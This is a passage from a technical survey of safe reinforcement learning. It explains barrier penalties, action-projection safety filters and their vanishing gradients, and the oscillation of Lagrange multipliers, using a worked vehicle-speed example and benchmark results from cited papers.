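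Staying safe also requires more measurements. For non-convex problems, LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ measurements to reach an approximate solution with error ε, while the known minimum without a safety requirement is on the order of 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 128 instead of 16. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the barrier's steepness near the limit and the sensitivity of its estimated gradient.

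Their result for non-convex problems guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where progress stops, which could be a poor policy. Ni and Kamgarpour apply the same algorithm to constrained Markov decision processes and prove that the final policy is close to the best one, using on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples. A comparable multiplier method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples but guarantees only that violations average out to zero over training. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration.

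Their proof assumes that the policy keeps exploring, which common policy classes stop doing as they become deterministic. It also assumes that every policy near the limit has some direction in which its slack increases at a minimum rate. Without that, training can come exponentially close to the limit and need an enormous amount of data. They tested the algorithm only in a small grid world. IPO was also safe throughout training there, but only after the researchers tuned its step size by hand. It is not known whether the extra data is unavoidable or a product of this algorithm.

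### The central path

A designer can remove a barrier's bias by weakening the barrier gradually. As m falls to zero, the best point for each m traces a curve, called the central path, that ends at the constrained optimum. In the speed example, the central path is v = 4 − √(1 + m/2) with y = 0.

Forsgren and colleagues give conditions under which the path is smooth and its distance from the optimum shrinks at least in proportion to m. One condition is that every active constraint has a positive multiplier. If the speed limit were 5, the vehicle's preferred speed, the multiplier would be zero and the slack would be √(m/2). For m = 0.01, that slack is 0.07, about 28 times the slack under a limit of 3.

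Classical methods follow the path by lowering m in stages. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, found a way to stay near it without adding any penalty to the objective. Their method, C-TRPO, builds on TRPO, which picks each new policy to improve reward as much as possible within a trust region, the set of policies no further than δ from the current one. TRPO measures distance by how much the action probabilities change (the KL divergence). C-TRPO adds a barrier to this distance:

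KL + β·[φ(s′) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(s′ − s)] ≤ δ,

where s and s′ are the slack before and after the update, and φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep at zero slack.

If φ is −log, the bracket equals s′/s − 1 − log(s′/s), so it depends only on the fraction of slack that remains. With β = 1 and δ = 0.02, an update can use at most 19% of the current slack.

For small steps, the method multiplies the reward gradient by the inverse of the matrix

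G + β·φ″(s)·∇C∇Cᵀ,

where G is TRPO's usual curvature matrix. In IPO, the steep part of the barrier adds to the gradient and makes it explode. In C-TRPO, it divides the gradient and slows any movement that would change the cost. Movement along the limit keeps its normal speed, so the very large curvature does some good here, as it does in Newton's method.

In the speed example, with G equal to the identity matrix and β = 1, the speed rises at a rate close to 4s² near the limit, so after a training time T the slack is about 1/(4T). The central path has the same slack at m = 1/T, so the policy behaves as if it faced a barrier that weakens as training continues.

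The barrier introduces no bias because the objective does not change. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, stays inside the limit and converges to the best feasible policy.

The practical version falls short of this because it has to estimate the slack s and the change in cost. It also uses φ(s) = s·log s, which performed better than the logarithm in the paper's experiments but restricts updates less near the limit. The algorithm's quadratic approximation permits a change in cost of up to √(2δs/β), which exceeds the entire slack once s falls below 2δ/β. The algorithm rejects updates that it predicts will cross the limit, but those predictions are noisy.

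When a policy crosses the limit, C-TRPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. It returns to normal training once the cost falls to 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25. This gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents the policy from getting stuck at the limit, but the policy gives up reward during recovery. *SB-TRPO* (2025) avoids separate recovery phases for this reason and mixes the reward and cost directions in every update.

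Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. C-TRPO's combined reward was competitive with the best, its final cost was below the limit on average, and its violations over all of training were notably smaller than those of the other high-reward methods. P3O had even smaller violations but got less reward. C-TRPO's results depended heavily on accurate cost estimates, and its reward began to fall once β exceeded 1, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL divergence. *CSPO* describes its updates near the limit as conservative but stable.

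### A penalty that recedes

C-TRPO is slow to compute, and its update is undefined outside the limit. The same researchers addressed both problems in C3PO (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*). It adds a simple penalty to PPO:

κ·max{0, ΔC − min(s, 0.05s)},

where ΔC is the estimated change in cost and κ is a weight, which the researchers set to 30 and varied on a linear schedule during training. An update may use up to 5% of the remaining slack without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises in a straight line, so its slope never exceeds κ and cannot explode. If the policy is over the limit, s is negative and the minimum is s itself, so the penalty lasts until the update removes the whole violation.

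A vehicle that starts at a speed of 2 has a slack of 1. If each update uses the full 5% of the remaining slack, the slack halves about every 14 updates and falls below 0.01 after 90. The barrier recedes as the vehicle approaches, so it does not hold the final policy away from the limit. But κ must be large enough to slow the approach. The reward gradient at a speed of 2 is 6, so a κ of 3 would not hold the vehicle back at all.

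The table compares C3PO with C-TRPO and PPOLag, which uses an adaptive multiplier. The cost limit is 25 on every task, and the figures are averages over five seeds.

| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO cost | PPOLag reward | PPOLag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,019 | 13.2 | 3,210 | 28.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 2,841 | 12.1 | 3,033 | 23.2 |
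| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,746 | 12.2 | 5,814 | 12.7 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,621 | 17.7 | 240 | 38.8 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 34.0 | 0.3 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 22.5 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 20.2 | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 1.0 | 25.3 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

C3PO and C-TRPO each met the limit on six tasks, and PPOLag met it on four. On CarButton, C3PO's cost was more than twice the limit. On Humanoid and RacecarCircle, its cost was at most 20% of the limit and it got less reward than C-TRPO. Although C3PO removes the bias in theory, it did not bring these policies to the limit within 10 million steps.

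### Does reaching the limit early trap training?

Milosevic and colleagues argue that C3PO's slow approach to the limit also leads to better final policies. The limit is a curved surface in the space of a neural network's parameters. A policy that reaches it early has to look for improvements along that surface and may settle at a point that is only locally best. For example, a vehicle might use up its risk allowance by driving fast on a rough road. A smoother road might allow more speed for the same risk, but every small change towards it could lower the reward or break the limit.

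Unrestricted policies have no such traps, because mixing in a little of any better feasible policy is always a small improvement. A neural network may be unable to represent that mixture, so the networks people actually train could plausibly get trapped, but this argument does not establish how often they do.

The direct evidence is thin, consisting of a schematic drawing, training curves that the researchers describe as hand-picked, and the benchmark results. On HalfCheetah, PPOLag stayed within the limit and earned 23% more reward than C3PO. It also earned more on Humanoid. Its failure on Hopper looks like a bad local optimum, but it exceeded the cost limit there, whereas the argument concerns policies that stay within the limit but earn little reward.

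PointPush fits the argument better, since PPOLag met the limit there and earned far less reward than C3PO. But C-TRPO, which is also supposed to follow the central path, earned only 1.0.

P3O is the closest comparison, because C3PO becomes P3O if the 5% allowance is raised to 100%. C3PO earned more reward overall. However, in their C-TRPO paper, Milosevic and colleagues had attributed P3O's low reward to final policies that stopped well short of the limit, which is the opposite of reaching it too early.

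Liu and colleagues provide some independent support. They noticed that CPO always stopped improving once it satisfied the constraint, while IPO kept finding better policies. But the two methods differ in many ways besides when they reach the limit. A fairer test would vary only C3PO's 5% allowance, keep the schedule for κ and the starting policies the same, and check whether runs that reach the limit sooner end with less reward at the same cost.

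### Capping the barrier's gradient

Another way to prevent an exploding gradient is to replace the steepest part of the barrier with a straight line. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use the penalty

−(1/τ)·log s, if s ≥ 1/τ²

−τs + (2/τ)·log τ + 1/τ, otherwise.

The two pieces meet smoothly, where both have a slope of magnitude τ. The penalty is defined on both sides of the limit, so it still pushes back a policy that crosses. Errors in the estimated slack cannot make that push larger than τ or reverse its direction.

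With τ = 100, the speed example has the same optimum as with m = 0.01. The straight section starts at a slack of 0.0001, much closer to the limit than the optimum is, so the cap removes only the most extreme gradients and the condition number is still about 800.

The cap also removes the guarantee that the best policy under the penalty is feasible. With τ = 2, the barrier's gradient has a magnitude of at most 2, while the reward gradient at the limit is 4, so the vehicle ends up at a speed of 4, as it did when the multiplier was fixed at 2. The cap therefore has to be above the true multiplier, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

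Yang and colleagues also add a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost, to encourage exploration there. Their bound on the lost value is 1/τ for each constraint, as in IPO, plus a term for the largest possible bonus, so the bonus adds to the bias.

The new method was tested on four running robots with six seeds each, and each limit was set at half the cost of an unconstrained policy. The new method finished within the limit on all four robots, while IPO exceeded it on three, by 3% to 9%. IPO got a higher reward than the new method on Ant and HalfCheetah, but only while over the limit. On the other two robots, the new method got the highest reward of all seven methods.

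These results do not isolate the effect of the cap. The new method also uses the bonus, and it divides its gradient by a curvature matrix, as TRPO does, while IPO takes plain gradient steps. Any of these differences could explain the lower cost.

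## Vanishing gradients when unsafe actions are corrected

A safety filter can make gradients vanish because the training signal no longer reflects how unsafe the policy's proposed actions were. A barrier penalty, by contrast, can make gradients explode near a limit.

Suppose the vehicle in the speed example is at speed 2 under a limit of 3, and its action is a change in speed. The filter allows an increase of at most 1 and replaces any larger proposal with 1. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 both become 1 and earn a reward of 21. For any proposal above 1, the executed action stays at 1, so its derivative with respect to the proposal is zero. The reward still rises by 4 per unit of executed speed, but by the chain rule its derivative with respect to the proposal is 4 × 0 = 0.

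The lost gradient does no harm here, because an increase of 1 is the best permitted action, but it does harm when the best action is well inside the permitted range. Suppose the limit is 6 and the vehicle is at its preferred speed of 5. A policy that always proposes an increase of 3 reaches 6 and stays there, earning a reward of 24 instead of 25. Proposing a slightly smaller increase leads to the same corrected action, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't move the policy toward the lower speed.

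### Many proposals, one action

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one is a projection. When an action has several components, projection removes only part of the gradient. Suppose the safe actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, nᵀa ≤ b, where n is the unit vector pointing straight out of the safe side. Projection moves an unsafe action a to

a − (nᵀa − b)n.

The Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, is

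I − nnᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a gradient by this matrix keeps the part that runs along the boundary and deletes the part along n. If the vehicle also steers, and the filter limits only its speed, a policy that proposes too much speed can still learn to steer better, but it can't learn to slow down. At a corner where two boundaries meet, projection can delete two components at once.

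*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying problem action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe actions map to the same safe action. Every unsafe action on the line running straight out from a boundary point maps to that point, and at a corner, a wedge of unsafe actions maps to the corner. These actions have the same consequences, so the learner cannot find out from experience which of them was closer to being safe.

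### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a projection filter. In one, the filter is part of the environment, which corrects the actions the policy proposes, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. The reward critic scores the proposed actions. Since aliased actions all have the same true score, an accurate critic is flat along n, and a policy trained on the critic's gradient gets no signal in that direction.

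In the other design, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic scores only executed actions, so it can still have a slope at the boundary. But the gradient has to pass back through the filter, whose Jacobian removes the component along n. This happens at every correction, whereas in the first design, errors in the critic may leave some useful slope.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. They also prove that the two designs produce identical updates from the same starting point when the policy chooses actions at random and the critic scores only states, as in A2C. Their analysis assumes a convex safe set, so that the nearest safe action is unique. It leaves out PPO and SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient.

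A2C learns from the results of random proposals instead of differentiating through the filter, so it can leave the flat region if some proposals fall inside the permitted range. In the example with a limit of 6, suppose the proposals have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 2% of them are small enough to earn more than the corrected action. If the mean is 1.5, about 30% are.

The two designs can lead to different results when the policy is deterministic. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with the TD3 algorithm on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns over seven training runs, where higher (less negative) is better. The last three columns show remedies, each with the best of four weights.

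| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with correction penalty | Policy, with added loss | Policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave much lower returns on three of the four tasks, and several of those runs never converged. This fits the theory, although the returns alone do not show that the other design did better because its critics were inaccurate. With A2C, the two designs gave identical returns, as the proof predicts.

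Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are. Individual results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 on the navigation task.

### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy when the filter is in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

r − w‖a − a_safe‖².

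In the example with a limit of 6, the filter cuts a proposal of 3 to 1, a correction of 2. With w = 1 the penalty is 4, and it shrinks as the proposal gets smaller, so its gradient pushes the policy to propose less. Once the proposal reaches 1, the penalty is zero and the ordinary reward gradient drives the updates. In principle the penalty does not change the best executed behaviour, because a policy can always avoid it by proposing the corrected action.

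The penalty's effect depends on its weight, and the penalty helps most when the policy relies heavily on the filter. On the quadrotor task with TD3, the filter intervened 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with a penalty weight of w = 2, and the return improved from −49.4 to −42.8. On the pendulum task, the filter almost never intervened even without a penalty, and every weight lowered the return, in the worst case from −11.5 to −45.5.

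With A2C, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 gave only −156. On the navigation task, every weight made A2C worse. The filter's interventions also rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100 with the heaviest one. A penalty on corrections should reduce them, so the penalty seems to have disrupted learning rather than made the policy too cautious.

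When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't fix the vanishing gradient, because the filter's Jacobian still removes the same component. Designers therefore add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss, so that its gradient bypasses the filter. This added loss accounts only for the current step, and its gradient is zero once the proposed action reaches the boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a second critic, called a penalty critic, that predicts the total of all future penalties from the proposed action. It can draw the policy from the boundary into the interior. With TD3, it did better than the added loss on the two balancing tasks and the energy task, where safety and performance mostly go together. The added loss did better on the navigation task, where an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal and the best safe action is usually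 on the boundary. The energy comparison is less certain because the paper lists identical added-loss results for TD3 and A2C, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

Both of these remedies require differentiating through the filter, so training took roughly 4 to 12 times as long as with the filter in the environment. A designer could reasonably start with the filter in the environment, add a penalty if the filter intervenes often, and try several penalty weights.

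### Mappings that keep proposals distinct

Another approach replaces projection with a mapping that never sends two proposals to the same action. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) study the ray mask, which pulls every action in a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. The linear version scales distances along each line so that the most extreme possible proposal lands on the set's boundary. They also introduce a hyperbolic version, which changes safe proposals less and compresses unsafe ones more than the linear one does.

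Suppose the vehicle's proposed changes can range from −3 to 3, and changes between −1 and 1 are safe. The table gives the executed action for three proposals, with the derivative in brackets.

| Proposal | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 (1) | 0.2 (0.33) | 0.54 (0.72) |
| 1.5 | 1 (0) | 0.5 (0.33) | 0.91 (0.18) |
| 3 | 1 (0) | 1 (0.33) | 1 (0.01) |

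Walter and colleagues prove that the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank almost everywhere, so no component of the gradient disappears, though one can still become very small. At a proposal of 3, the hyperbolic version passes on only 1% of the gradient. The linear version passes on a third everywhere but also changes safe actions, so a vehicle that should speed up by 0.6 has to propose 1.8.

The experiments on these mappings mainly used SHAC, an algorithm that computes gradients by differentiating through the simulator. SHAC must also differentiate through the filter, so any gradient component lost there directly affects its updates. Each setting had ten runs, and the average returns exclude runs that got stuck.

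On a pendulum with a one-dimensional action, where projection deletes the whole gradient, two of the ten runs with projection got stuck. One got stuck without a filter and none with the linear ray mask, but these numbers are too small to show much. On a quadrotor, the mean return was −157 without a filter, −333 with projection and −251 with the linear ray mask. Adding the squared correction to the loss raised projection's return to about that of unfiltered training. The hyperbolic ray mask also needed this added loss term to do well, and with it gave the best filtered result on the quadrotor.

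On an energy task, SHAC did far better with the linear ray mask (−8,793) than with projection (−89,167) or no filter (−114,164). Walter and colleagues suggest that smaller gradients may have stabilised learning in a noisy environment. PPO did far better with projection (−2,293) than with the ray mask (−339,006), so the ray mask's full-rank mapping does not help every algorithm.

They also tried a shortcut that keeps the ray mask but treats its Jacobian as the identity matrix. This passes on the whole gradient, and it closed the gap to unfiltered training on the quadrotor. However, the shortcut can lead the policy to the wrong point on the boundary if the action with the highest reward is unsafe. Five of the 30 runs got stuck, with at least one on each of the three tasks.

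The ray mask is also slower than projection. On the pendulum, training took about 5 times as long with projection as without a filter, and 8 to 10 times as long with the ray mask. The difference should be smaller when the designer specifies the safe actions directly, because the algorithm then doesn't have to search for their centre.

### Training with the filter switched on

Filters can also make learning easier by keeping the learner out of useless or dangerous states. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have broken the limit. Their filter predicted the drone's motion and made the smallest correction that left it a safe way to continue. They subtracted α times the squared correction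 from the reward and started every training episode in a state the filter could certify as safe.

The table shows the return of each finished policy with and without the filter, out of a possible 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
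| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

When the filter was on, policies that had trained with it did at least as well as most of the others, but the differences were small compared with standard deviations of about 14. The clearest benefit was safety during training, where the filtered policies violated constraints on about 0.2% of steps and the unfiltered ones on 67% to 83%. The filtered policies also learned in fewer steps, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

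Some of the gain in learning speed came from the safe starting states, which the unfiltered policies did not have. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022) criticised earlier safe reinforcement learning studies for giving only the safe method easier starting states. When Hamilton's team corrected for this and similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, however, tested each change separately and found that safe starts improved both convergence and the final return.

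The benefit also appeared on a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, which flew each policy five times. The policy trained with the filter and α = 1 achieved a return of 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. A policy trained with only a penalty for violations achieved 312, so the filter added little to the final return.

Designers also have to decide whether to record the proposed action or the executed one when the filter makes a correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to actions that never took place. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that on-policy methods such as PPO must record the proposed action. These methods adjust the probability of the action the policy chose and treat the filter as part of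 the environment. Off-policy methods can record either. Recording only executed actions avoids a flat critic, but the critic then has no data on unsafe proposals and must extrapolate their value.

### What happens when the filter is removed

A policy can depend heavily on its filter, as the last column of the quadrotor table shows. With α = 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the filter was turned off. Action aliasing probably explains the drop. In the speed example, a vehicle at speed 2 under a limit of 3 does equally well by proposing 1 or 3 while the filter is on, so nothing in training stops its proposals from drifting upwards. Without the filter, a proposal of 3 takes it to 5. A heavier penalty keeps the proposal close to the executed action, which is probably why the return stayed high without the filter at α = 10.

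A policy can earn a high return without the filter and still be unsafe. All the quadrotor policies violated constraints when the filter was off, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and evaluated each with and without its filter. They also warn that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it.

A policy that depends on the filter may trigger it constantly. Training with the filter does not reliably prevent this. On the quadrotor balancing task, the filter still intervened 194 times per episode after such training. The task matters too, since the pendulum policy trained in the same way hardly needed its filter.

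Adding a filter only after training can be worse than training with it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had four-legged robots race each other to a touchdown line in simulation, where leaving the field, falling or causing a collision lost the game. Policies trained with the filter, and with no penalty for corrections, won 76.5% of their games, compared with 37% to 56% for four other methods. Giving those methods the same filter after training made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the added filter lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to 22 points. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

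These results are compatible with the proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter need not lower the long-run return. Their theorem is about the best policy and algorithms that converge to it, so it does not rule out training that is slow or gets stuck. It also covers only a policy that keeps using the same filter. In their experiments with a simulated car, training with a filter matched or exceeded the return of unfiltered training. One of their filters allowed no violations and made learning faster on a circling task, probably because the learner wasted less time on unsafe attempts.

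Designers who plan to keep the filter may therefore leave out the correction penalty so that it does not compete with the task. *FAITH* (2026), for example, trains a PPO policy through a learned filter and includes no safety term in the reward.

A policy that will run without a filter has to learn to propose safe actions itself. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a filter and a reward term that discouraged proposals needing correction. The real robot, a Unitree G1, then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The researchers removed the filter because humanoids have little time and computing power to spare at each control step, and because noisy sensors give a filter inaccurate information. Without it, the robot has no independent check on unsafe proposals, so its safety depends on how well the training carries over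 to new situations.

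## Oscillation around the limit during training

Multiplier oscillation, the swing between violation and excessive caution, occurs across the successive policies that training produces, though each policy may behave steadily. In the speed example, training might produce a vehicle that always drives at 5, then after some updates one that always drives at 2.3, and later one that always drives at 3.2. An engineer who watched a single episode would see a constant speed and no sign of the oscillation.

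### Why the multiplier overshoots

Suppose training holds the policy fixed and picks the multiplier λ that minimises the Lagrangian. Only the term λ(d − C) depends on λ. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the minimising λ is zero if the cost C is below the limit d and the largest allowed value if C is above it, even when the cost is known perfectly. If the cost equals the limit, all allowed values of λ are equally good.

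If the multiplier were capped at 10, it would be 0 at a vehicle speed of 2.99 and 10 at 3.01. No speed would single out the correct multiplier, 4. If training then found the best speed for each multiplier in turn, the vehicle would alternate between speeds of 5 and 0.

Gradient updates soften this jump by moving the multiplier a little at a time. When the updates are small, training behaves like continuous motion:

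dv/dt = 10 − 2v − λ

dλ/dt = k(v − 3)

The dual rate k is the speed at which the multiplier learns, relative to the policy. Write x for the excess speed, v − 3. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + 2x′ + kx = 0,

which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. Solutions of the form e^(st) satisfy

s² + 2s + k = 0, so s = −1 ± √(1 − k).

If k is at most 1, the speed settles without oscillating. If k is above 1, the roots are complex, and the speed oscillates around the limit with an amplitude that shrinks in proportion to e^(−t).

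The table follows a vehicle that starts at its preferred speed of 5 with a multiplier of zero. If the policy's step size is 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates. The accumulated excess is the speed above 3, added up over time. The last row includes a correction explained in the next subsection.

| Dual rate k | Proportional feedback K | Lowest speed | Time until the speed stays within 0.1 of the limit | Accumulated excess |
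|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.00 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.99 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

A multiplier that updates slowly avoids oscillation but leaves the vehicle over the limit for a long time. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for multiplier methods had relied on slow updates, so training could go through many policies that violated the limit before the penalty took full effect.

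With k = 10, the multiplier reaches 7.4, nearly twice its correct value, just as the speed first falls to 3. It cannot fall earlier because it rises as long as there is any violation. The multiplier therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag when training simulated robots. This lag is typical of integral control, in which the control signal is a running total of past errors.

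The curvature of the reward damps the swings in this example. If the reward were 4v, the multiplier at the limit would still be 4, but the equation would become s² + k = 0 and the swings would never shrink. Reinforcement learning resembles this case in that total reward and total cost are both linear in the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair.

Large steps also weaken the damping. With the original reward and k = 10, the swings shrink by about 5% per update at a step size of 0.1 and do not shrink at 0.2.

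### Responding to the current violation

Stooke and colleagues add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current violation. In the speed example, a term K(v − 3) changes the equation to

s² + (2 + K)s + k = 0.

The friction rises from 2 to 2 + K, and when k = 10, a K of about 4.3 is enough to stop the oscillation. With the linear reward, the equation becomes s² + Ks + k = 0, so the new term provides friction even where the reward provides none. The term does not change where training ends, because it is zero at the limit. For a policy with many parameters, it adds the matrix K·∇C∇Cᵀ to the friction, which damps only movement that changes the cost.

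The full rule also responds to the latest increase in cost:

λ = max(0, K_P·violation + K_I·accumulated violation + K_D·latest increase in cost).

This is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. In the speed example, a derivative term of strength D multiplies s² by 1 + D, as extra mass would. This slows the approach to the limit, but it also lets oscillation begin at a smaller k, 1/(1 + D). Stooke and colleagues also warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. They apply it only when cost is rising, and on one task it removed the overshoot and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit.

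In most of the Safety Gym tasks tested, the ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. Raising K_I far enough removed the oscillation but lowered the reward. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, which disrupted learning about reward. With a proportional term, a moderate K_I was enough to remove the oscillation. Adding the term also reduced total violation over training on all four tasks in this comparison for every K_I below 0.1.

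The designer still has to choose the gains, and Stooke and colleagues set theirs by hand. Too much proportional feedback slows the last part of the correction. With k = 10 and K = 98, for example, the remaining excess speed takes about 7 units of time to halve.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If the vehicle's reward were ten times larger, the correct multiplier would be 40, and all the gains would have to grow tenfold for training to behave the same way. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly the same when they multiplied the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10.

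Later comparisons suggest that PID gains do not carry over well between tasks. In the *CSPO* experiments, training with a PID multiplier gave a reward of 2,798 on HalfCheetah, close to the best result within the limit. On PointGoal it gave only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for an ordinary multiplier. Spoor and colleagues also found that final costs varied more with PID than with the ordinary rule.

### Following a moving target

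*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* addresses two causes of oscillation. Early in training, the policy may be far over its limit, and an attempt to remove the whole violation at once causes overshoot. Later, the policy's own learning keeps pushing the cost around in ways the multiplier does not anticipate. The remedy is active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique that estimates the combined effect of all unknown influences and cancels it. The update rule is

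λ = (a + ωb)·e + (b + ω)·e′ + ωa·∫e − r″.

Here e is the gap between the current cost and a moving target r, a and b are gains, and ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts. The target starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. For a vehicle that starts at a steady speed of 5, the target could be 3 + 2(1 + t)e^(−t), which is about 4.5 after one unit of time and about 3.1 after five.

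Once the target reaches the limit, this is a PID controller whose three gains depend on a, b and ω, so only the moving target and the procedure that sets ω from the observed costs are new.

The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit, for four base algorithms on two simulated tasks.

| Base algorithm | CarPush, ordinary | CarPush, PID | CarPush, ADRC | RacecarGoal, ordinary | RacecarGoal, PID | RacecarGoal, ADRC |
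|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every case, but it made little difference for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. Its two new elements, the moving target and the ω component, both seem to help. In a separate PPO test on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% with the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the ω component, compared with 79% for PID.

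The method still needs tuning. In the PPO tests on RacecarGoal, raising *a* from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%. The procedure for setting ω divides small differences between successive costs by one another, which is fragile when the costs are noisy. The stability proof covers a simplified model of training, and all the experiments were simulated. Starting the moving target above the limit also means allowing some violation on purpose, which is harder to accept on a real machine.

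### A separate price for every state

A limit that must hold in every state needs a multiplier for every state, and in practice a neural network has to compute these multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Because the network generalises, an overshoot in one state's multiplier spreads to those of similar states. The network can also lose the correct multiplier for a dangerous state that the current policy has stopped visiting.

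Suppose the speed limit is 3 in town and 6 on the motorway. The correct penalty weights are 4 in town and 0 on the motorway. If the network raises the weight in town and the motorway weight rises to 1 as a side effect, the vehicle slows from 5 to 4.5 on the motorway, although 5 is already below the limit.

Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. First, it adds a penalty on the squared violation to the policy's objective. In the speed example, a penalty of (K/2)(v − 3)² adds K to the friction, exactly as proportional feedback does. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) argues that this equivalence holds in general. Stooke and colleagues had noted that when the cost is curved, the penalty brings in that curvature too, which does not always help the damping.

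Second, ALaM computes a target for the multiplier in each state x,

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

and trains the network to match it by regression. F(x) is the predicted future cost from that state, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The usual method instead moves the network's weights along a gradient, which distorts the intended change in the multipliers. ALaM also raises ρ by 1% whenever the overall violation is too large for the current ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

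Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost in their graphs. The ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID and a standard squared penalty reduced the oscillation, but often also reduced reward. Oscillation increased when the researchers replaced the regression step with gradient updates, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

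The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a simulated robot moved faster, the multiplier rose around each obstacle, where the robot needed more room to brake. The ordinary network gave almost every location a high multiplier at high speed.

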